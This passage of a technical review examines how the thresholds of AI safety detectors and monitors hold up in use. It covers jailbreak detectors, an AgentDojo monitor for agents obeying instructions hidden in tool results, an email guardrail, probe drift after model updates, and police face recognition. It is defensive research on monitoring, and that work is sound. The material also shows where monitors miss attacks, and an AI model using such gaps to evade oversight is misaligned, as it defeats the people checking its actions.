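Setting a threshold on 200 prompts and testing it on 500 both introduce sampling noise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that this noise would produce a measured rate above about 9% only one time in 20. Sixteen of the 20 measured rates are above 9%. The 20 results are not independent, because all the detectors share the same prompts, but a rate of 25% is far above what sampling noise would produce for any single detector.

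They also recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample. The false-positive rate remained below the rate with the Dolly threshold, so the small calibration set was not the main problem. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so hidden attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts were not the main problem either.

Another explanation applies to MTK and the linear probe, which both use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Harmless Dolly prompts therefore score unusually low, and the threshold comes out too low for other traffic. Excluding exact duplicates, as Tehabsim and colleagues did, does not fix this. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity do not learn from Dolly, and they also exceeded the budget on ToxicChat with all four models.

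Recalibration on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, which is as close to the stated 5% as the sample sizes allow. It also lowered the detection rate, which had depended partly on the extra false alarms. On Llama-2, MTK had caught 96.5% of jailbreaks while flagging almost a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts. After recalibration, it caught 57% with a false-positive rate near 5%.

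The average hides large differences between attack families. MTK caught 11% of one family's attacks on Llama-2 at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. When a threshold is set on 1,000 prompts, its false-positive rate typically varies by 0.7 percentage points, so chance in the choice of calibration prompts can noticeably change how many of such a family's attacks are caught. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average for any model, although their average AUC was as high as 0.96.

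ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular service. Thresholds set on one of them came closer to the target error rate on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, but still missed it somewhat.

### New tasks for an agent monitor

In the AgentDojo benchmark, an AI agent uses tools, and some of the tool results contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Gao built monitors that predict, just after the agent has read such a result, whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal. Each case consists of ten attempts at the same assignment. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any attempt in which the agent behaved safely.

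Gao calibrated on 100 cases and tested on cases built from other user tasks. For a 10% false-alarm budget, the certified rule set the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score. Four scores were above it, which gave an upper confidence bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. On the test set, the monitor that reads the model's activations raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that reads only visible text and one that uses both each raised 15, or 20.0%.

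To see whether bad luck could explain this, Gao used a beta-binomial distribution, which combines the two sources of sampling noise. If nothing changes between calibration and use, the realised rate of a threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 96, which has a mean of 5.0%. Given that rate, the number of false alarms among 75 new cases is binomial. Averaging over all possible rates gives

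$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{75}{k}\,\frac{B(k+5,\;171-k)}{B(5,\;96)},$$

where B is the beta function. This distribution has a mean of 3.7 false alarms and a standard deviation of 2.5. The probability of 14 or more is 0.17%. Even if the threshold's true rate had been exactly 10%, the chance of 14 or more would have been only about 1.6%.

The test cases therefore very probably differed from the calibration cases in some way that raised the scores. The text monitor failed too, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to activations. However, Gao's calculation treats the 75 cases as independent, and they come from only four suites of tasks. At the stricter 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the suite that simulates the messaging service Slack. If cases from one suite tend to trigger alarms together, 14 alarms are less surprising than the calculated 0.17% would indicate.

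With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the activation monitor raised none but caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. An operator who saw only the false-alarm rate would have thought the threshold was safe.

### New templates for an email guardrail

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail for AI agents that answer email. It flags replies that share much of their wording with stored messages the agent has read, because an agent that copies a malicious instruction may pass it to another agent. Some legitimate replies also share much of their wording with those messages, for example when a user asks for a quotation.

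Xiao collected 192 legitimate calibration replies from each of two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. The threshold was just above the fourth-highest score, to allow at most three alerts on these replies. There were no alerts for either model, so the four highest scores must have been tied. On 192 legitimate replies from each model to new request templates, with stored messages in new formats, the threshold produced 15 alerts for gpt-6-luna (7.8%) and 69 for gpt-6.1-sol (35.9%).

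Sampling noise could account for Luna's result but not for Sol's. The 192 test replies come from 24 templates with eight replies each. If replies from the same template tend to score alike, Luna's 15 alerts amount to about two templates. If two of the 48 templates score this high, the chance that both end up in the test half is about one in four. Sol's 69 alerts amount to about nine templates, and the chance that all nine end up in the test half is less than one in a thousand. In an earlier run where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no alerts on the test replies. Xiao changed the templates and the message formats together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

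The stricter, calibrated threshold also eliminated most of the guardrail's detection. With Luna, 19 replies passed an injected instruction on to later agents. The guardrail caught 11 of them at the default threshold, where it also flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate test replies, but only one at the calibrated threshold.

### When the underlying model changes

Many monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. If a company replaces the model but keeps the probe and its threshold, the same harmless prompt can get a different score.

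Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, isolated the effect of model updates by running the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept both fixed. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second data set as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. They averaged each comparison over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, which removes most of the sampling noise. The table shows five of the comparisons. The second column is the average ratio of the false-positive rate after the update to the rate before it.

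| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught, before | After | AUC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | × 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
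| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

("Base" models have learned only to predict text, and "instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions.)

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the last row, it fell to nearly zero, and the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before. The AUC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, so a team that checked only the AUC would have seen no problem.

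An update can raise a detector's false-positive rate without changing its AUC. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, so that a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is then only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The AUC stays the same because the prompts are still ranked in the same order. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old harmless scores to the new mean and standard deviation, which predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Shifting the mean alone did so in only 46 cases.

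How often updates cause this problem is less clear. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase of the study, but in only two of the nine in the second, and in another of those nine it fell by over half. The first phase consisted mostly of updates from base to instruct models, and Shire and Kim gave the instruct models plain prompts without their usual chat formatting. In the second phase they used each model's own format, which changed along with the model in three of the updates. Comparing the two phases therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of update from that of the prompt format.

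Fine-tuning a model for safety may raise a detector's false-positive rate more than general fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B briefly on a safety data set and, separately, on general instructions. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate rose to 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after the general training. Each figure comes from one training run.

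Some updates also make a detector's scores worse at ranking examples. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes for four kinds of content on two models, across 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of combinations after quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and in 43% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. The share was 54% for fine-tuning on top of a quantised model. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and probes for refusals the least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary probes on one model lost 0.08 to 0.10 in AUC after fine-tuning but little after quantisation. Probes based on how a prompt relates to a fixed set of reference prompts lost much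 less.

If a probe's AUC has fallen because harmful prompts no longer score higher than harmless ones, a new threshold can restore the false-positive rate but not the detection. In Duan's experiments, the updated model usually still contained the information needed to separate the prompts, since probes retrained on it regained 98% of the lost AUC in the median case. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which worked in all 111 combinations that needed repair, judged by AUC. Shire and Kim tried the same idea but kept the old threshold. With one way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every comparison, so a team that realigns a probe still has to reset its threshold.

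### Recalibration

The most direct remedy is to collect harmless cases from current traffic, score them with the current model and set the threshold again. The operator doesn't need examples of new attacks to meet a limit on false positives. Meeting a limit on selective risk requires labels for a random sample of accepted cases, because new kinds of harm also change that risk.

After a model update, the operator can rescore stored harmless prompts and reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. In the Mistral example, detection fell from 79% with the old threshold to 35% with the new one, slightly below the 40% before the update. The apparent gain in detection had therefore come from the extra false alarms.

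With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, their rule puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. By the binomial formula, about 46% of such thresholds still have a realised rate above 1%, and the rate typically varies by 0.3 percentage points between thresholds. An operator who needs a guarantee can apply the umbrella algorithm to the new scores instead.

Resetting the threshold on old prompts does not help if the traffic has also changed. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

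*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes recalibrating detectors with every release. Security teams retrain their detectors constantly because attacks change quickly, but Berlin assumes that harmless traffic is comparatively stable. The method converts each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which, for example, 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so customers can keep their thresholds when the model changes.

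Berlin calculates that it takes about 64,000 harmless cases to keep the false-positive rate within 25% of a 0.1% target, with 95% confidence. In a test calibrated on about 60,000 harmless credit-card transactions, the false-positive rate on fresh data was 0.1005% for a 0.1% target. For a 0.01% target, it was 0.0093%, but this figure is based on 13 flagged transactions. The test used one detector and one random split, so it supports the method's arithmetic but not the assumption that harmless traffic stays the same.

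Repeated recalibration also makes a bad threshold more likely at some point, because a certified rule's tolerance applies to each calibration separately. If a team recalibrates every month and each calibration has the full 10% chance of a bad threshold that the rule tolerates, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Setting a smaller tolerance for each calibration reduces this risk but requires more data.

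### Weighting the calibration cases

When the mix of cases changes, an operator can sometimes keep the old calibration set and give more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. The weight of a case is

$$w=\frac{\text{share of its kind in current traffic}}{\text{share of its kind in the calibration set}}.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 900 harmless instructions and 100 harmless chat messages, but current traffic is half instructions and half chat messages. To match this mix, each instruction gets a weight of 0.56 and each chat message a weight of 5. If a threshold flags 3% of the instructions and 12% of the chat messages, its false-positive rate is 3.9% unweighted and 7.5% weighted.

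The price is a smaller effective sample, because a few cases now carry much of the weight. A common measure is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 360 in this example, down from 1,000.

Weighting can work well when its assumptions hold. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* studies models that predict a robot's next state with an error margin.

In this 2026 study, the margin was meant to contain the true state 90% of the time. As the researchers moved the test data further from the calibration data, the margin contained it only 82%, 69% and then 55% of the time. With weights, the rate stayed at about 91%, even when the researchers estimated the weights from data. At the largest shift, the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73.

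Weighting assumes that only the mix of cases has changed. A chat message that was harmless before must still be harmless and must get the same score. Every kind of case in current traffic must also appear in the calibration set. If the calibration set contains no images from a new generator, there are none to weight more heavily, so weighting could not have helped with the held-out generators or valves.

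The operator also has to know the weights. Aldirawi and colleagues prove a weighted version of their bound on the average risk, with an allowance for sampling error proportional to the largest possible weight. They leave open what guarantee remains when the weights are estimated. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends weighting to selective risk. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which compares methods for that problem, notes that one existing guarantee assumes the estimated weights are accurate enough.

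In practice, developers use rough weights. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone. The safeguard weights each calibration case by how common its app is in recent use relative to the calibration set, and caps extreme weights. This needs no new labels, but the weights don't account for differences in what users ask for within the same app. The paper does not claim that the weights restore the original guarantee.

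Before any cases from a new group arrive, the operator can only apply the strictest of the existing per-group thresholds, which is safe only if the new group is no harder than the hardest group in the calibration set. Once cases arrive, the operator can label some and recalibrate, but certifying a threshold for the new group alone requires the full minimum sample from that group.

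## Observations of detectors in use

British police face recognition is one of the few detectors whose stated error rate outsiders can compare with results from the field. London's live cameras have produced far fewer false alerts than official guidance allows. A second system, which searches a national database of custody photographs, returned false matches far more often for some groups than for others. Police chiefs raised its threshold, then reversed the decision a month later.

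Both systems score how alike two faces are. A false positive is a match with the wrong person, and a miss is a failure to match someone whose photograph is on file.

### London's live cameras

A live facial recognition system checks every face that passes a camera against a watchlist and alerts officers when the similarity exceeds a threshold. The College of Policing, in *Key performance metrics* (2022), advises that in most scenarios no more than 0.1% of the people who pass should trigger a false alert.

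Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the facial recognition software for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. About 400 recruits walked past police cameras during real deployments, and Mansfield later ran the video against watchlists of different sizes. London's Metropolitan Police now uses a stricter threshold than the software's default of 0.6. The deployments listed in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) from January to 7 September total 13 confirmed false alerts among about 4.1 million faces.

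| | Threshold | Watchlist | False-alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| College of Policing's limit | any | any | 0.1% |
| Mansfield's test | 0.60 | 10,000 | 0.017% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2026 | 0.64 | 15,000–19,000 | 0.0003% |

The force itself decides which alerts were false. It counted about 40 further alerts as true without confirming them, and a few others are missing from its breakdown. Even if all of these were false, the rate would be 0.0014%. The highest rate at any single deployment was 0.028%, from one false alert among 3,500 faces.

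The stated rate held because the threshold has a very wide margin. False alerts increase roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so Mansfield's result at a threshold of 0.6 implies a rate of about 0.03% for a watchlist of 18,000. That threshold would have met the limit too, but with about 1,200 false alerts in 2026 instead of 13. The force may also have updated the software since the test. The plug-in rule would have lowered the threshold until the rate was just under 0.1%, so London's experience is weak evidence of how that rule performs. The roughly 250 deployments can't provide a violation rate either, because they all used the same threshold.

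The limit is loose. A system that just met it would have raised about 4,100 false alerts among the same 4.1 million faces, compared with about 2,400 true alerts, so most alerts would have been wrong. In 2026, about 0.5% of alerts were false. According to South West Londoner, a local news site, the share was 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. A force can quote a false alert rate of 0.0003% or 0.5% for the same system, depending on whether it divides the number of false alerts by the number of faces or by the total number of alerts.

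Eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts in an earlier period, when more than three million faces were scanned, were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the proportion of people scanned who were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, and if a quarter were, about 0.04% of the time. Without an estimate of that proportion, the small sample is not a sufficient answer. In Mansfield's test, significantly more Black than Asian or White recruits triggered false alerts at thresholds below 0.6, but the differences were not significant at 0.6 and above.

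### One threshold, different groups

The US standards institute NIST has tested face recognition at fixed thresholds for years. In *FRTE Demographics*, it sets one threshold for each algorithm so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall, then measures the rate separately by age, sex and region of birth. NIST attributes the differences in false match rates to higher scores for some groups than others, which can happen when a group is under-represented in the training photographs. The effect is the same as when a model update shifts all the scores but the threshold stays the same.

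False-positive rates at the same threshold can differ widely between groups. One NIST test used a database of 1.6 million photographs and a threshold that gave men aged 30–45 a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, the rate for another group, also defined by age and sex, was about 1 in 35.

British police have used a Cognitec algorithm to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the system returns the most similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 recruits and a database of about 180,000 images. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one candidate.

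| Threshold | Correct matches found | False positives, all | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the system finds the correct match in over 99% of searches at the setting the police use, but gives no false-positive rate. On the test's figures, a hit rate that high implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the database returned someone else, rising to at least 9.9% for Black women.

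The test included 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, but they came from only 401 recruits, so these rates are less precise than they would be if the searches were independent. The laboratory's standard error for the 2.7% is 0.5 percentage points, about twice what independent searches would give, which makes the effective sample size only about 1,000. For Black women, the standard error is 2.6 points, so their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. That range is still far above the rate for White women.

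The overall rate also depends on whom the police search for. With the same algorithm and the same threshold of 0.7, the laboratory calculated a false-positive rate of 34% if searches were spread equally across six groups defined by ethnicity and sex, but 13% if they followed the pattern of arrests. White men make up most arrests, and their photographs rarely produced false matches.

This table does not establish the false-positive rate in real use. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives every search more chances to find a lookalike. If each comparison were independent, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%. But NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Security-camera pictures are also lower in quality than the recruits' photographs, which could lower the scores of both true and false matches.

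### A stricter threshold and its reversal

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the technology's bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

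Whether the forces lost good leads or bad ones is the crucial question, and those two percentages can't answer it. Let π be the share of searches for people who are in the database, h the share of these searches that find the right person, and f the false-positive rate. The share of searches that return a match is then approximately

$$F=\pi h+(1-\pi)f.$$

Very different values fit the same two observations:

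| | People in the database | Hit rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad leads lost | 15% of searches | 99%, then 92% | 48%, then 0% |
| Only good leads lost | 56% of searches | 100%, then 25% | 0%, then 0% |

The first row uses the laboratory's hit rates for good photographs, with a threshold of 0.8 before the change and 0.9 after it. In that row, the higher threshold removed a very large number of false matches and few correct ones. In the second row, it removed three quarters of the correct matches. The actual effect was probably somewhere in between, because real pictures are worse than the laboratory's. The police could find out by rerunning old searches for people they have since identified by other means.

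Limited evidence comes from Police Scotland, where almost 98% of searches produced no lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. If other forces had similar results, officers must have rejected most of the possible matches they saw. But the 98% includes both searches where the system missed the person and searches where the person was not in the database.

The Home Office's main reply to the test was that a trained operator and an investigating officer must review each match and look for other evidence before they act. It also bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition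 technology report* (2025).

Human review can catch false matches only if officers know that they need to check. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 findings that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough further enquiries. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match.

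### Misses among unflagged cases

Officers can check an alert from London's cameras by stopping the person, but nobody finds out when a wanted person walks past without one. The published counts of alerts and faces therefore don't show how many people the system misses. If it catches 89% of the people on its watchlist, as it did in Mansfield's test at a threshold of 0.6, the roughly 2,400 true alerts in 2026 imply about 300 misses. If it catches 70%, they imply about 1,000.

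A low false-alert rate can be a sign that a detector catches very little. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports on a trial in which London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false-alert rate was about 0.0002%, slightly better than on London's streets, but a system that never raised an alert would have had a rate of zero. The police can't tell from these counts whether few wanted people passed or the system failed to recognise them.

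Short deployments leave even the false-alert rate uncertain. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists a three-day operation at the port of Holyhead with 2,038 faces and no alerts. With so few faces, the actual false-alert rate could be as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence), above the College of Policing's limit.

The College of Policing's method for measuring misses is to put police staff on a separate test watchlist, have them walk past the cameras, and count how often the system recognises them. This measures the hit rate only for people like the volunteers, under the conditions of the test. Mansfield's recruits came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and had no reason to hide their faces. Even so, the hit rate varied from 83% to 94% depending on the surroundings. It was also 83% for people under 20, partly because the cameras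 lost sight of shorter people in crowds.

Operators of AI safety filters have the same problem, although they can at least read the conversations their filter accepted. But harmful ones are rare. If one accepted conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a team that reviews 1,000 at random will find none about 90% of the time, even though a service that accepts a million conversations a day would let through 100 harmful ones daily. Reviewing conversations that scored just below the threshold will usually find more, but it misses harmful requests that the filter scored as clearly safe. Planting attacks avoids the shortage of examples, but it measures the miss rate only for attacks the team has thought of.

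### False-positive rates across retrained detectors

The security company Cisco uses Berlin's recalibration method, described earlier, to keep false-positive rates stable when it retrains its detectors. If a customer chooses a setting that blocks about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, a new model should not silently change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

Cisco's rule of thumb is that 16/p harmless cases are enough to estimate a false-positive rate of p to within 50%, with 95% confidence. For a target of 0.1%, this means 16,000 cases, and the actual rate could still be 0.15% without any change in the traffic. Cisco's evidence is the credit-card test already described, not false-positive rates measured on customers' traffic. Cisco warns that the method does not replace fresh harmless data or monitoring for changes.

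A customer who wants to check the false-positive rate after an update usually sees only the share of requests flagged. With F for that share and π for the base rate, the formula from the police database gives the limits

$$\frac{F-\pi}{1-\pi}\le f\le\frac{F}{1-\pi}.$$

The lower limit assumes that the detector catches every attack, and the upper limit assumes that it catches none. A negative lower limit is treated as zero. Cisco says attacks are usually less than 0.1% of traffic. If the share of traffic flagged jumps to 0.5% after an update, attacks can account for at most 0.1 percentage points of that, so the false-positive rate is at least 0.4%. But if the share rises only to 0.15%, the false-positive rate could be from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the customer can't tell whether the update pushed the rate above the 0.1% target.

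During a wave of attacks, the base rate may be far above 0.1%, and limits calculated from 0.1% would then no longer hold. The customer can instead review a random sample of the flagged requests to estimate how many of them were harmless. Dividing that number by total traffic gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate as long as most traffic is harmless. The Metropolitan Police calculates its 0.0003% by the same division.

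## How a safety audit should test and report a threshold

A safety audit has to measure both the realised risk of the threshold in use and the violation rate of the rule that chose it. Fresh labelled cases give an estimate of the realised risk, but estimating the violation rate takes many repeated calibrations. The audit needs the violation rate because a plug-in threshold may happen to be within budget even though the rule chooses thresholds that exceed the budget about half the time, and the team will probably use that rule again after the next model update.

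The audit can proceed in six steps.

1. Write down which error the budget limits, what counts as one case, and which population the budget applies to.
2. Freeze the detector, and keep the data for fitting, calibration and testing apart.
3. State the rule, the budget α, the tolerance δ and the type of confidence bound, then set the threshold and record it.
4. Score the test set once and report the error rate with an interval.
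5. Repeat the calibration many times, with random splits and with splits that hold out whole groups.
6. Report the violation rate with its interval, the size of the excess, the detection or acceptance rate, and how often the rule returned no threshold.

### Naming the error, the unit and the population

Gao proposes that developers settle eight things before they evaluate a monitor, and calls the list a contract. The last column shows the choices for the AgentDojo monitor described earlier, which predicts whether an AI agent will obey instructions hidden in a tool result.

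| Field | What it fixes | AgentDojo monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the event to predict | the agent carries out the attacker's goal |
| Observability | what a monitor without access to the model's activations could see | all text up to and including the tool result |
| Identity | which cases count as the same and must stay in one data set | the user task, with a fixed model |
| Timing | when the monitor takes its score | just after the agent reads the tool result |
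| Unit | what the operator counts as one alarm | a case of ten attempts |
| Comparator | the simpler monitor to beat | text features plus forecasts from a larger model |
| Calibration | the data and rule for the threshold | highest safe-attempt score in each calibration case, certified rule |
| Cost | what alarms and misses cost | false alarms against attacks caught; cost of intervening not measured |

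The observability and comparator fields matter only if the developer claims that the monitor beats a simpler one. The unit directly affects the error rate. Results varied sharply when Gao changed the number of attempts per case, so a developer who chose the unit after seeing the results could pick one that makes the monitor look better.

The audit should describe the population with a source and a date, such as "harmless conversations on this service in October 2026", because "harmless prompts" is too vague. Tehabsim and colleagues want developers to report where the calibration prompts came from, because thresholds set on curated instructions flagged up to 30% of harmless prompts from real users.

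The auditor should also decide in advance what would count as a useful result. Gao required the monitor to catch at least 80% of attacks at each budget, and required at least 40 test cases with a successful attack. The test produced only 38, so Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient" and did not add cases. Two more would have made no difference, since the activation monitor caught only 20 of the 38 even at the looser budget. The auditor should still keep to the minimum, because bending a small requirement makes larger ones harder to enforce.

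### Freezing the detector and separating the data

Developers usually make many choices before they set a detector's threshold, and each choice can use up data. *ShiftGuard* used 45,000 images to train a classifier, 2,000 to choose among versions of it, 2,000 to build the scores that predict its mistakes, 1,000 to certify thresholds and 10,000 to test them. The candidate thresholds came from the images used to build the scores, so the calibration labels did not influence the list.

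An auditor who receives a finished detector should ask for a list of all the data used to develop it and collect calibration and test cases that overlap with none of it. Even published training and test splits can overlap. In a benchmark for predicting when a model will refuse a request, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data, and reported results for the other 762 separately. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for testing systems such as fingerprint readers and face recognition, similarly bars anyone whose biometric data helped to develop or tune a system from taking part in its test.

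Freezing the detector means recording the exact model, settings and threshold, for example with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The record should state whether the detector flags scores equal to the threshold, which can matter a great deal when scores tie. Gao's early files recorded this rule incorrectly, and Gao disclosed the correction even though it changed none of the test decisions.

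Some detectors have a random component that the auditor also has to freeze. MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, compares each prompt with a random selection of reference prompts. They ran it with about 50 random seeds on each of four models. The seed in the released configuration had the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They do not speculate about why. Testing only the released configuration would overstate how well MTK is likely to perform with a new draw of reference prompts. On one model, MTK caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of a particular family of attacks, depending on the draw. If the developer plans to redraw the reference prompts after release, the audit should cover several draws.

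The auditor should score the test set once and keep awkward cases, such as runs in which an AI agent crashed. Dropping those runs could remove the most unusual tasks, which may also be the most likely to trigger false alarms. ISO/IEC allows testers to discard samples only under criteria set in advance, and requires them to report how many they discarded.

### Stating the rule

Zhou and Wang recommend that any paper on a "risk-controlled" system state the type of bound, the value of δ, and the data split. The paper should also report the number of candidate thresholds and the correction for searching them, since readers can't check the bound without them.

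*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of a filter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, is fairly careful but doesn't report how reliable its threshold rule is. Goehausen and Sousa tested the filter on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They set out to fix two bad habits in such evaluations: tuning the threshold separately for each benchmark and not disclosing it. They use one threshold throughout, compare a random split of the prompts with one that keeps near-duplicates together, and give confidence intervals. They also admit to "double-dipping" in their comparisons with competitors, where they chose thresholds on the same prompts they then scored.

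The main threshold, however, comes from a version of the plug-in rule. Among the thresholds with a measured false-positive rate of at most 1%, this version selects the one with the best F1, a measure that combines precision and detection. It uses no upper confidence bound or tolerance. The paper describes the data for this choice once as the held-out predictions behind the main results and once as separate validation data. If the first description is right, the main false-positive rate is at most 1% by construction.

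Goehausen and Sousa also chose a threshold in each of five folds of the data, this time for the best F1 alone. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which they describe as tight clustering. F1 was between 98.5% and 98.7% in every fold, so it seems to depend very little on the threshold. This is plausible because about 73% of the prompts are attacks (inferred from their F1 for a filter that flags everything), so false alarms have little effect on F1. The false-positive rate could still differ a lot between 0.20 and 0.65, so reporting it for each of the five thresholds would have given an operator much more information.

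### How precise is one test?

Suppose a filter flags 5 of 500 fresh harmless conversations. The measured rate is 1%, but the realised rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For x flags among M independent cases, the exact 95% interval runs from

$$\text{Beta}^{-1}(0.025;\;x,\;M-x+1)\quad\text{to}\quad\text{Beta}^{-1}(0.975;\;x+1,\;M-x).$$

A test would produce x or fewer flags 2.5% of the time if the realised rate were at the upper limit, and x or more flags 2.5% of the time if the rate were at the lower limit.

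| Flags | Harmless test cases | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.3–2.3% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 0.7–1.4% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 0.9–1.1% |

A vendor could write "1% false positives" on a data sheet after any of the three tests. Based on the smallest test, an operator with a million harmless conversations a day would expect between 3,000 and 23,000 daily false alarms. Based on the largest, the range would be 9,000 to 11,000.

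*Biometric Testing Best Practices*, an older guide, offers two rules for planning a test. Under the Rule of 3, which gave the minimum calibration sizes, 300 independent trials without an error support a claim of an error rate of 1% or less, with 95% confidence. Under the Rule of 30, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. Both rules are too optimistic when trials are related, so the auditor should then use the effective sample size or calculate the interval by resampling whole groups.

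Showing that a rate is below a budget takes more data than estimating it roughly. With 1,000 harmless test cases and a 5% budget, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is within budget only if the filter flags 38 or fewer. A filter with a realised rate of 4% would meet that limit only about 41% of the time. The auditor would need roughly 2,800 cases to give the same filter an 80% chance of showing that it is within budget.

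### Test results and certificates

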